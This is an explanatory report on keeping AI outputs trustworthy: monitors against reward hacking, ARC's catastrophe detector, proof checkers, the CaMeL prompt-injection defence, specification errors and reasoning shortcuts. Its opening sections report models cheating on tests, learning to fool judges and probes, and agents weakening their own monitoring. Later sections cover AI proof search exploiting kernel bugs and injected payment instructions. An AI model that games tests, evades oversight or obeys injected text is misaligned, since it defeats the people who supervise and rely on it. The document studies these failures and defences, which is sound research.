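Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied what happens when developers penalize the behaviour a monitor flags. They gave a model with 4 billion parameters programming problems that it could pass without solving, by replacing the function that runs the tests. One monitor was a larger language model that judged the code. The other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. With either monitor, most training runs still ended in cheating.

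The researchers then simulated monitors that knew the truth but gave a random wrong answer 10% or 30% of the time. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors are less harmful because they give the model no pattern to learn. Passing the tests by cheating earned 3.5 points, and a 3-point penalty in 90% of cases reduced this to 0.8 on average, less than the 1.25 or so earned by an honest attempt. If a model can learn which cheats a real monitor misses, it can bring its chance of being caught below 75%, and cheating then earns more than honesty again.

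The models did learn such patterns. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and in 29% with the judge. Probes failed in two stages. The model first used cheats that the probe already tended to miss, and later its internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower readings.

Using several judges may not solve this. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the runs examined, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30–34% on the same outputs. The judges' misses were evidently correlated, so the second row of the table on independent detectors would be too optimistic here.

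How developers use the monitor also matters. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. Under the heaviest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Dropping flagged drafts from training instead of penalizing them stopped the changes in internal activity that misled probes, but the model could still use cheats that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping drafts had no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

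Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat, where the loophole was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, better-designed monitors reduced this agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In short biographies, the model cheated by inventing facts. A stronger and stricter judge cut the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points, but the best probe cut it by only 9. No method removed cheating entirely without some loss of performance. These results come from one small model with known loopholes, and larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways.

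A low monitor reading doesn't show whether training has worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports that runs differing only in their random seed reached the same low reading, though some rarely cheated and others cheated almost all the time. Developers need a separate measure that training hasn't influenced. Keeping a detector out of the reward helps, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) warns that some optimization pressure on the detector remains if developers use its results to stop a run or change the run's settings. Capable agents can also affect the checks directly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them.

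### ARC's catastrophe detector

ARC describes a simple plan for using a detector against the worst failures. Developers first build a *catastrophe detector* C, perhaps from many copies of a language model that investigate each output at length. C returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, so the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from a distribution D measures how often the model M produces catastrophic outputs. Developers then use *adversarial training*, adjusting D to make this average as high as possible and M to make it as low as possible. This would let them fix dangerous behaviour before any user encountered it.

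ARC considers this a good starting point with two main gaps. A model that is smarter than the detector could produce a catastrophic output that the detector rates as safe. Even a perfect detector would be hard to train against, because developers usually estimate the average by running the model on random inputs. If a catastrophe happens once in a trillion inputs, a million samples will almost certainly contain none, and training has nothing to correct. Some triggers may also be impossible for developers to produce, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody can factorize.

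ARC proposes estimating the probability of rare events from the structure of the network instead of waiting for one to occur. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and the structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, but estimating all three conditions separately takes about three million. The result depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

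The general goal is an algorithm that takes a network and an explanation of its structure and estimates the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*. ARC expects such an algorithm to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure it can use. The explanation would be meant for the algorithm, and people might not be able to understand it.

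ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success on simple networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They could also sometimes estimate, with an error below 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with similar computation. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), suggests that training on such estimates could teach a model to avoid a rare event it had never encountered. But the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, so it can't check any model in use today.

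The problem of a model that fools the detector is further from a solution. ARC proposes to explain why the detector normally returns 0, and then flag any output for which it returns 0 for an unusual reason. Training would penalize flagged outputs as well as detected catastrophes. The ARC researcher who reviewed the programme in 2026 writes that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

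Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that a new method may be necessary. He writes that penalizing bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid being penalized, and he thinks recent evidence has made this more likely. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Even people optimistic about monitoring, he writes, typically expect it to fail once humans can't recognize malicious behaviour when someone points it out. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

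## The argument for free generation behind a small trusted checker

A capable model might fool ARC's catastrophe detector, because the detector only estimates whether an output is harmful. Some properties can be tested exactly instead. Designers can then let the model search freely, as long as its output has no effect until a small, exact mechanism has built or certified it. They have to trust that mechanism and the rule it enforces, but not the model. Mathematicians have worked this way for about half a century.

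### Theorems that only the inference rules can make

The oldest example is LCF, a *proof assistant* from the 1970s. A proof assistant is a program that helps people construct proofs and guarantees each step is valid. As Paulson recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Robin Milner designed the programming language ML specifically to support proof assistants. ML has *abstract types*, whose values only a few designated functions can create. In LCF, "theorem" is an abstract type, and the functions that create theorems are the rules of logic.

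One such rule takes a theorem of the form P → Q and the theorem P, and returns the theorem Q. Suppose a program has the theorems P → Q, Q → R and P. It can apply the rule to P → Q and P to get Q, and then to Q → R and Q to get R. If it tries to combine Q → R with P, the function returns an error instead of a theorem. A programmer can build any search on top of these functions, including one that a language model guides. A bad search wastes time, but it can't produce a false theorem if the rules are sound and ML protects the type properly.

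The payment company could do the same with a type called "order ready to send", which only one function can create. The function would use the amount and recipient to determine whether the order needs sign-off. If so, it would require a sign-off record, which only the manager's own software can issue. The model could propose any payment but could no longer enter an unjustified "yes" in S, although the manager might still sign without checking the order.

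### Checking a finished proof

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean stores each finished proof as an object, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it step by step. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type, so the kernel computes the type of the value and compares it with the statement. Nobody has to trust the software that helps find the proof, all of which stays outside the kernel.

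LCF guarantees its theorems by construction, while Lean checks them afterwards. Paulson considers stored proofs unnecessary because an abstract type already protects the theorems, and he adds that the proofs take up a lot of memory. But stored proofs let anyone recheck the theorems with different software on a different computer. Both systems accept only statements that follow from the rules.

A mask would be much harder to build for this task than a checker, because it would have to block every token after which no valid proof of the chosen statement could follow. Before the first token, that means deciding whether the statement has a proof at all, and no algorithm can do this for every statement in a logic rich enough for arithmetic. Checking a finished proof is routine. A mask can still keep the text grammatical, but the model has to find the proof by searching.

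An exact checker accepts no bad drafts, however many the search covers. If a detector misses a few bad drafts, a long enough search will probably find one of them.

### When the checker has a bug

The argument for free generation no longer holds if the checker has a bug, because a search for anything the checker accepts can then find invalid proofs that exploit the bug. If the target statement is false, the search can succeed only by exploiting a bug.

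In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one complicated kind of definition. Nanoda made that check, but the proof used an expression that got past it because of a different bug. The two bugs were unrelated, but a single proof exploited both. Using independent checkers gives much less protection when a search can look for proofs that exploit bugs in all of them.

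Users could trigger the bug only through *metaprogramming*, in which a user's code sends definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting this feature so that nobody could write the attack. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, called the idea misguided, because an attacker could also write the compiled proof file directly. The developers repaired the kernel instead, within an hour of receiving a short demonstration.

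Paulson drew a different lesson, writing that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. An up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof, since its developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Rechecking evidently has some value, though it doesn't protect against bugs that both checkers share.

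The developers' longer-term answer is a checker that has a proof of its own soundness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a first attempt in which a checker had to justify each of its steps in a small LCF-style system, which was too slow for practical use. Breitner's next attempt, con-leche, has a general proof that everything it accepts is consistent with set theory. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

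Some trust is still necessary. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof about con-leche assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The compiler that turned con-leche into a running program might also have bugs, so Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

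### What AI had proved by late 2026

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took years of expert work. *CompCert*, a C compiler proved to translate programs correctly, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, at 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

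The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20, 2026, has 17 million lines. The hypothesis concerns the inputs at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them have real part ½. Nobody had to read 17 million lines to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

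- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and its Rust translation. They worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

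*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows roughly how much smaller the statement is than the proof. The full export contains 1,468,418 definitions and theorems, but the five main statements, which include a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, need only 51,692 of them. Con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche because the release that came with Lean couldn't process one definition and so neither accepted nor rejected the proof. In the terms used earlier, the older release was incomplete, which is inconvenient but doesn't risk accepting a false proof.

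Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied the same approach to existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, after fixing bugs in some of them. The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny share of them, since the number of different 64 MB inputs has more than 150 million digits.

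According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 test programs on inputs under 64 MB and rely on mathematical models of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor. Under these conditions, each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantees don't cover applications that call a library in ways the tests don't, or wrong answers that a library returns without crashing.

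OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A compiled program with 18,000 processor instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. For one program, the Linux kernel's zlib data-compression code, Claude also proved that it follows its published specification, a much stronger property than not crashing.

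Proofs about compiled code reduce what people have to trust. The model of the processor still has to be right, but a compiler bug can't make the program that runs differ from the one the proof covers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this reason for working on compiled x86 programs. x86 processors are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more common.

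### Certificates and restricted plans for agents

An AI agent can also attach a proof to its own work. Karayannidis proposes treating an agent that builds a data pipeline as an untrusted producer that must supply a certificate showing that the pipeline meets its specification. The person in charge reviews the specification and checks the certificate, but doesn't have to read the code. This is practical because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. The certificate may be a formal proof or a record of evidence, but only a proof can be checked exactly, since a person reviewing a record may overlook something.

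Most of what agents do doesn't come with a proof, but a program can still control which actions they take. The main threat here is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in material it will read, such as an invoice that tells it to pay a different account. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defence called CaMeL in 2025. It splits the work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan line by line:

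1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python.
2. The second model reads the outside material and extracts values from it, such as an amount or an account number. It can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter runs the plan and keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks these labels against a security policy.

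Suppose a user asks the agent to pay an invoice. The plan is to find the invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account and send the money. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice and the model that reads it can't act. The hidden text could still cause the second model to extract the wrong amount. If the plan instead took the account number from the invoice, a policy that accepts only numbers from the company's list of suppliers would stop the payment. The policy would work however persuasive the hidden text is, because the interpreter compares labels and doesn't judge the text.

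On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. The guarantee covers where data can go and which actions they can trigger, but not whether they are true. CaMeL also fixes its plan in advance, so it cannot handle some useful requests, such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on the outside material.

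### Objections

A checker can certify only the statement it is given. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) used an AI to help specify a bank-transfer service and proved that no transfer changes the total amount of money. The AI's formal version of the specification omitted the requirement that payers own the account they pay from. The proof didn't reveal this, because stealing from another customer's account leaves the total unchanged. A person found the omission in review. The proof also covered only the specification, and Farchi didn't establish that the generated program follows it.

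Mathematics has the same difficulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) finds that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that an AI translating a flawed argument into Lean can change its meaning until the code passes, and shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still proved, but readers who want to understand why it is true can't assume that the written proof explains what Lean checked.

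Another objection is that the trusted part doesn't stay small. Paulson argues that Lean's kernel is larger than it needs to be because it has built-in support for complicated data types. Other proof assistants derive these types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where mistakes can't lead to false theorems. Deriving them takes developers a lot of tedious work, which explains the temptation to put more in the kernel.

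The definitions behind a statement need trust too. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to Xena, no one is known to claim to have checked all of them carefully. Proofs are also becoming hard to recheck. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far. An agent's interpreter grows similarly, because each new tool needs a policy that somebody has to write correctly.

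The most serious limit is that many tasks have no proof to check. A company can certify that a manager approved a payment and that the account number came from its own records, but the accompanying letter still needs a detector or a careful reader.

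## Whether the intended meaning can be written as a rule

Masks, circuits and proof checkers guarantee that outputs satisfy a stated rule. The usefulness of that guarantee depends on how well the rule expresses what people want. Suppose the payment company receives a request for a large payment that no manager has signed off. The model correctly outputs "yes" for A (a large amount) and would correctly output "no" for S (sign-off). But the mask blocks "no" because the rule requires sign-off for large payments, so the finished order records an approval that nobody gave.

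Without the mask, the order would have broken the rule but reported the facts correctly, and a simple check would have stopped it. In the earlier example, the network gave invalid orders a total probability of 0.176, and the mask turned each into its approved counterpart. If the network was always right about S, 776 of every 1,000 masked orders state an approval, and 176 of those approvals never happened. Rejection sampling doesn't help when the request fixes the amount, because the system discards every truthful draft until the model writes "yes".

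### Form, consistency and truth

An order can satisfy some requirements and fail others.

| Requirement | Meaning | An order that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | Every field has a permitted value | S is "probably" |
| Consistency | The fields fit together as the rule demands | A is "yes" and S is "no" |
| Truth | The fields match the world | S is "yes" but no manager signed |

A grammar or a circuit can guarantee that a text is well-formed and consistent, but not that it is true. An order that says the manager signed this morning is true only if she did. Its text is the same either way, so a list of permitted texts can't separate the two cases.

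The company can fix this by not letting the model set S, as in the earlier design with an "order ready to send" type. The company's software fills in S from the managers' sign-off record, A from the amount and N from the list of known recipients. If the record contains no sign-off for a large payment, no valid order exists, so the designers have to add another outcome, such as holding the payment and asking the manager.

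After this repair, the truth of the order depends on the company's records instead of the model. The repair works only for facts that somebody has recorded. If the order had a field for the purpose of the payment, the model might have to infer the purpose from an invoice, and no lookup could confirm the answer.

### Valid but wrong outputs from small models

Chavan also tested whether outputs that match a schema have correct content, using 14 tasks that included writing JSON records, extracting data from receipts and calling outside functions. With constraints, every output matched its schema, but the content was not always correct. The table shows the models' average content scores, where 1 is perfect.

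| Model | Parameters | Without constraints | With XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Enforcing the form was sometimes enough to make the content fully correct. On a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. When the mask made them write numbers, the numbers were right, and their scores on the task rose from 0 to 1.

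Another task required a web search and an email. The smallest model called only the search function, with or without constraints, and its output was valid because the schema required only one call. Its score of 0.2 on this task is enough to lower a 14-task average from 1 to 0.943, so the missing email accounts for its entire shortfall. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.". Chavan's score for function calls checks whether the right functions and the required inputs are present, but like the schema, it doesn't check whether the email's text makes sense.

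A schema that required both calls would have ruled out the missing email, but somebody would have to write that schema for this particular request, and it would still accept the list of numbers. Chavan designed the small set of tasks by hand, and the models are tiny by current standards. The study is therefore better evidence of which errors constraints can't prevent than of how common those errors are.

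### Reasoning shortcuts

A rule can also be correct while its terms come to mean something else. This happens in *neuro-symbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with logical reasoning. In a common design, a network extracts *concepts*, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", from a photograph or other input. A fixed rule then derives the answer from these concepts. The training data usually includes only the right answers, because labelling every concept is expensive.

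*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a failure of neuro-symbolic systems called a *reasoning shortcut*. The system's answers are accurate and obey the rule, but its concepts don't mean what their names suggest.

Their simplest example is a system that adds two handwritten digits, reading each image separately. Suppose its training data consist of a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could learn to read all four digits correctly, but it could also learn to misread the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. Both sums would still be correct, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

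Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, counting each order separately, so 60 ways of reading the four images fit the data. Two more examples leave only the correct one:

| Training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same, plus 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The same, plus 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

The example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read the 5 correctly. Once the 5 is known, 5 + 4 = 9 determines the 4 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3. The 3 and the example 3 + 2 = 5 then determine the 2.

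More data doesn't always help. Suppose a self-driving car must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mixes up the two concepts still stops in exactly the right cases, even if its training data cover every combination. The confusion does harm when somebody reuses the concepts under another rule. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The network would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on. The payment rule has the same symmetry, so a network could swap "large amount" and "new recipient" without changing which payments need sign-off, until the company stopped requiring sign-off for one of them.

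Rules of the form "if P, then Q" allow an even simpler shortcut. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy such a rule by always denying P, especially when rules provide most of the training signal. A payment model would do this by classifying every amount as small and every recipient as known.

Shortcuts leave the formal guarantee intact. Marconato and colleagues conclude that an affected system is still usable where people need only accurate, valid answers, but that its explanations and concepts can't be trusted elsewhere. They find shortcuts in many published experiments and say it is hard to gauge how common they are in real applications. Some systems avoid the problem. In the experiments on sushi rankings and Warcraft routes, for example, training supplied the right value of every variable in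 the rule, so no hidden concepts could take on unintended meanings.

### When shortcuts can be excluded

Researchers can count a task's shortcuts before training. They count every mapping from true concepts to learned concepts that gives the right answer on all combinations in the training data, then subtract one for the correct mapping. The count depends on the rule, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the mappings the network can learn.

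According to a theorem that Marconato and colleagues review, if the count is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each input has one correct set of concepts.
- Each set of concepts leads to one answer.
- The network can't gain by hedging, meaning that spreading probability over concepts with different answers never makes an answer as likely as committing to one of them would.

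Restricting the hypothesis space can lower the number of shortcuts. Suppose a system sees two bits, each 0 or 1, and must say whether they differ. The training data include all four combinations. A network that reads both bits together can confuse (0, 0) with (1, 1), and (0, 1) with (1, 0), and still answer correctly. Each of the four inputs therefore has two acceptable readings, which gives 2⁴ = 16 mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If one function has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. Keeping that restriction and asking for the sum of the bits, instead of whether they differ, removes the last shortcut, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

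This generalizes to inputs with k parts that one function reads separately, provided the rule gives different answers for k copies of one concept and k copies of another. The concept error then shrinks towards zero along with the answer error, but its guaranteed limit shrinks only in proportion to the k-th root of the answer error. For two digits, making that limit ten times smaller means cutting wrong sums by a factor of 100.

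*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a network outputs 8 and 2 for every pair of digits that adds up to 10, without learning to read the digits. A network that applies the same function to each image can't do this, because it has to give two identical images of a 5 the same label.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a program that searches for every alternative reading a rule permits. In one example, four outputs must stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight readings satisfy these conditions. Telling the system that the first output means 0 leaves two, and also telling it that the second means 1 leaves only the correct one.

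A quicker test would be to check whether every swap of two concepts breaks the rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that a rule without shortcuts always passes this test, but some rules with shortcuts pass it too. For example, if three outputs must count upwards through 0, 1 and 2 and then start again at 0, every swap breaks the pattern, but shifting all three by one doesn't. Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a rule has shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

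The most direct remedy is to label the concepts during training. In the worst case, people have to label every combination. In results collected by Marconato and colleagues, concept labels did not remove every shortcut on a benchmark of driving images. An easier check is to train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks disagree, at least one has probably learned a shortcut, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

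### Errors in translating meaning into a rule

People, and increasingly AI systems, also make mistakes when they write the rule down. This happens even in mathematics, where statements are unusually precise. For example, the Lean code for some OpenAI results doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical statements in Lean, classifies such errors and attributes 103 of them, about 35%, to subtleties in how Lean represents types and operations. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A company using the same subtraction might require sign-off for any payment where "budget minus amount" is negative. The formula looks right, but the result is never negative, so no payment would need sign-off.

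Other errors come from wrong logical connectives, missing conditions or conventions that experts leave unstated. Some are already in the original text, because a typo has spread through the literature or the author didn't write what they meant. A company's written policy can have the same problem if it leaves a "large" payment undefined.

Successful compilation doesn't reveal these errors. *FormalRx* (2026) notes that a mistranslation can make the intended proof either impossible or trivial. A failed search for a proof at least gives people a reason to recheck the statement, but when the proof is trivial, it succeeds and the error can go unnoticed.

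Comparing a translation with an official version helps only if the official version is right. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes an exercise about the tail of the harmonic series (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) for which the benchmark's official version states a different proposition. Programs can look for warning signs, such as a counterexample to the statement or conditions that nothing can meet. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) finds that detecting many defects requires an understanding of meaning that current tools of this kind lack.

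*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes testing a translation by checking what follows from it. For the payment rule, a tester might check that the formal version requires sign-off for a large payment to a known recipient. A version that requires sign-off for every payment would also pass, so the tester must also include statements that should *not* follow, such as one requiring sign-off for small payments to known recipients.

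On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of informal and formal statements, the method detected 89.6% of mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful translations. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3% of mistranslations. The method relies on AI to produce the test statements and translate them into Lean, so the tests may contain errors. It improves the odds of finding a mistake, but it can't certify that a rule captures what someone meant.

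### A learned score instead of a rule

Some goals cannot be translated into a formula. Nobody has an exact definition of toxic language, so Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) replace the rule with a learned score in *TRACE Back from the Future*. Their system, TRACE, looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, as Ctrl-G does, but it computes the finished text's expected non-toxicity score instead of the probability that the text will satisfy a rule.

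TRACE makes this calculation fast by giving every token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying the weights together. A text of three tokens with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.18. It learns the weights in about ten seconds by imitating an existing judge of toxicity. Weng and colleagues confirm that the weights can't fully capture toxicity, because it doesn't fully break down into separate contributions from each token. Multiplication also ignores order, so a polite sentence and a random rearrangement of its tokens get the same score.

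In a talk that covers TRACE, Van den Broeck points out that a model can easily be non-toxic by giving the same bland response every time or by writing gibberish. The experiments therefore also measured naturalness and variety. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. High values suggest unnatural writing, and very low ones can indicate repetition.

| Method, applied to GPT-2 Large | Prompts with any toxic text in 25 tries | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
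|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 |
| GeDi, steering with smaller trained models | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 |
| DPO, training on preferences | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 |

DPO and TRACE reduced toxicity equally, but DPO's text was noticeably less varied. GeDi reduced toxicity only slightly and more than doubled the perplexity. TRACE avoided both problems fairly well, largely because it multiplies the score by the language model's own probability for each token, which favours natural text. The score itself does nothing to keep the text natural, and increasing its strength made the text less toxic but also less fluent.

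TRACE also gives no guarantee comparable to Ctrl-G's, because a low score only makes a token less likely. Some prompts still led to toxic text, as measured by an automatic classifier. TRACE builds a detector into generation, so the detector's errors affect the text it produces.

### What a partial rule is worth

Defenders of construction can accept all of this and still want the rule. A partial rule removes a whole class of errors, as it did with the prices on Chavan's receipts, and lets reviewers focus on the rest. Writing the rule down can also reveal what people had left vague. When Farchi asked an AI to prove that bank transfers never change the total amount of money, the AI first found problems in the specification. One formula added up account identifiers instead of balances, and the specification left open whether a balance could become negative.

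Such a rule can also remain valid after the software changes. When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 to 265 lines, but the rule about the total and its proof stayed the same. People can also review an explicit specification, which is how the missing ownership requirement mentioned earlier was found.

The reply is weaker when enforcing a partial rule hides an error. Forcing S to "yes" makes an unapproved payment harder to notice, and people may check an order less carefully if it looks complete. Designers can reduce this risk by enforcing consistency only between fields whose values come from reliable sources, and by allowing "unknown" wherever the model might lack the answer.

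When the payment company reads S from the managers' record, it can guarantee that every large payment and every payment to a new recipient has a recorded sign-off before it goes out. It still has to assume that managers look at what they sign. It can test this by occasionally sending them a faulty order to see whether they reject it.

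## Which rules can be enforced exactly at acceptable cost

Even if a rule captures exactly what a company wants, a computer still has to enforce it in reasonable time. How hard that is depends on which of these problems the system has to solve:

- *Validity*: does a finished output obey the rule?
- *Completability*: is there any way to finish a partial output so that it obeys the rule?
- *Counting*: how many valid completions does a partial output have, or how much probability does the model give them?

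Suppose the model has written "yes" for A (a large amount) on a payment order. The order is completable because the model can still write "yes" for S (sign-off), which leaves two valid completions, one for each value of N. In the earlier example, where the network gave "yes" for S a probability of 0.6 whatever the other fields were, these completions have a total probability of 0.6.

A filter only has to test whether a finished output is valid, while a mask has to test whether a valid completion exists after each token it might allow. Reproducing the model's own probabilities, conditioned on the rule, requires counting the valid completions. This is at least as hard as testing whether one exists, because a nonzero count means one exists.

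### What #P-hard means

The class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems of counting solutions, where a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

Counting can be hard even when finding a single solution is easy. Suppose a company has 30 payments to review and 30 reviewers, each qualified for only some of the payments. A standard algorithm quickly finds a way to assign one payment to each reviewer, or shows that there is none. Counting all such assignments is #P-hard.

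### How the difficulty depends on the kind of rule

In the table, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The counting column assumes that all outputs of a given length are equally likely.

| Kind of rule | Validity | Completability | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automaton | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Unambiguous context-free grammar | Fast | Fast | Fast |
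| Any context-free grammar | Fast | Fast | #P-hard, but fast to approximate |
| Any propositional formula | Fast | NP-complete | #P-hard |
| Rich type system | Usually possible | Undecidable in general | At least as hard as completability |

A grammar is *unambiguous* if each text has only one reading. A program can then count the texts of each length by combining the counts for shorter pieces, as *A Unifying Perspective on Succinct Data Representations* (2023) explains. If the grammar is ambiguous, this method counts a text once for every reading. The same overcounting happens at an OR gate when a program adds the counts for inputs that overlap.

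An approximate count is still possible. *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (2024) gives the first fast randomized method that works for any context-free grammar and, with high probability, comes within any chosen percentage of the true count. *From Alternation to FPRAS* (2025) extends the method to all texts up to a maximum length by adding up the estimates for each length.

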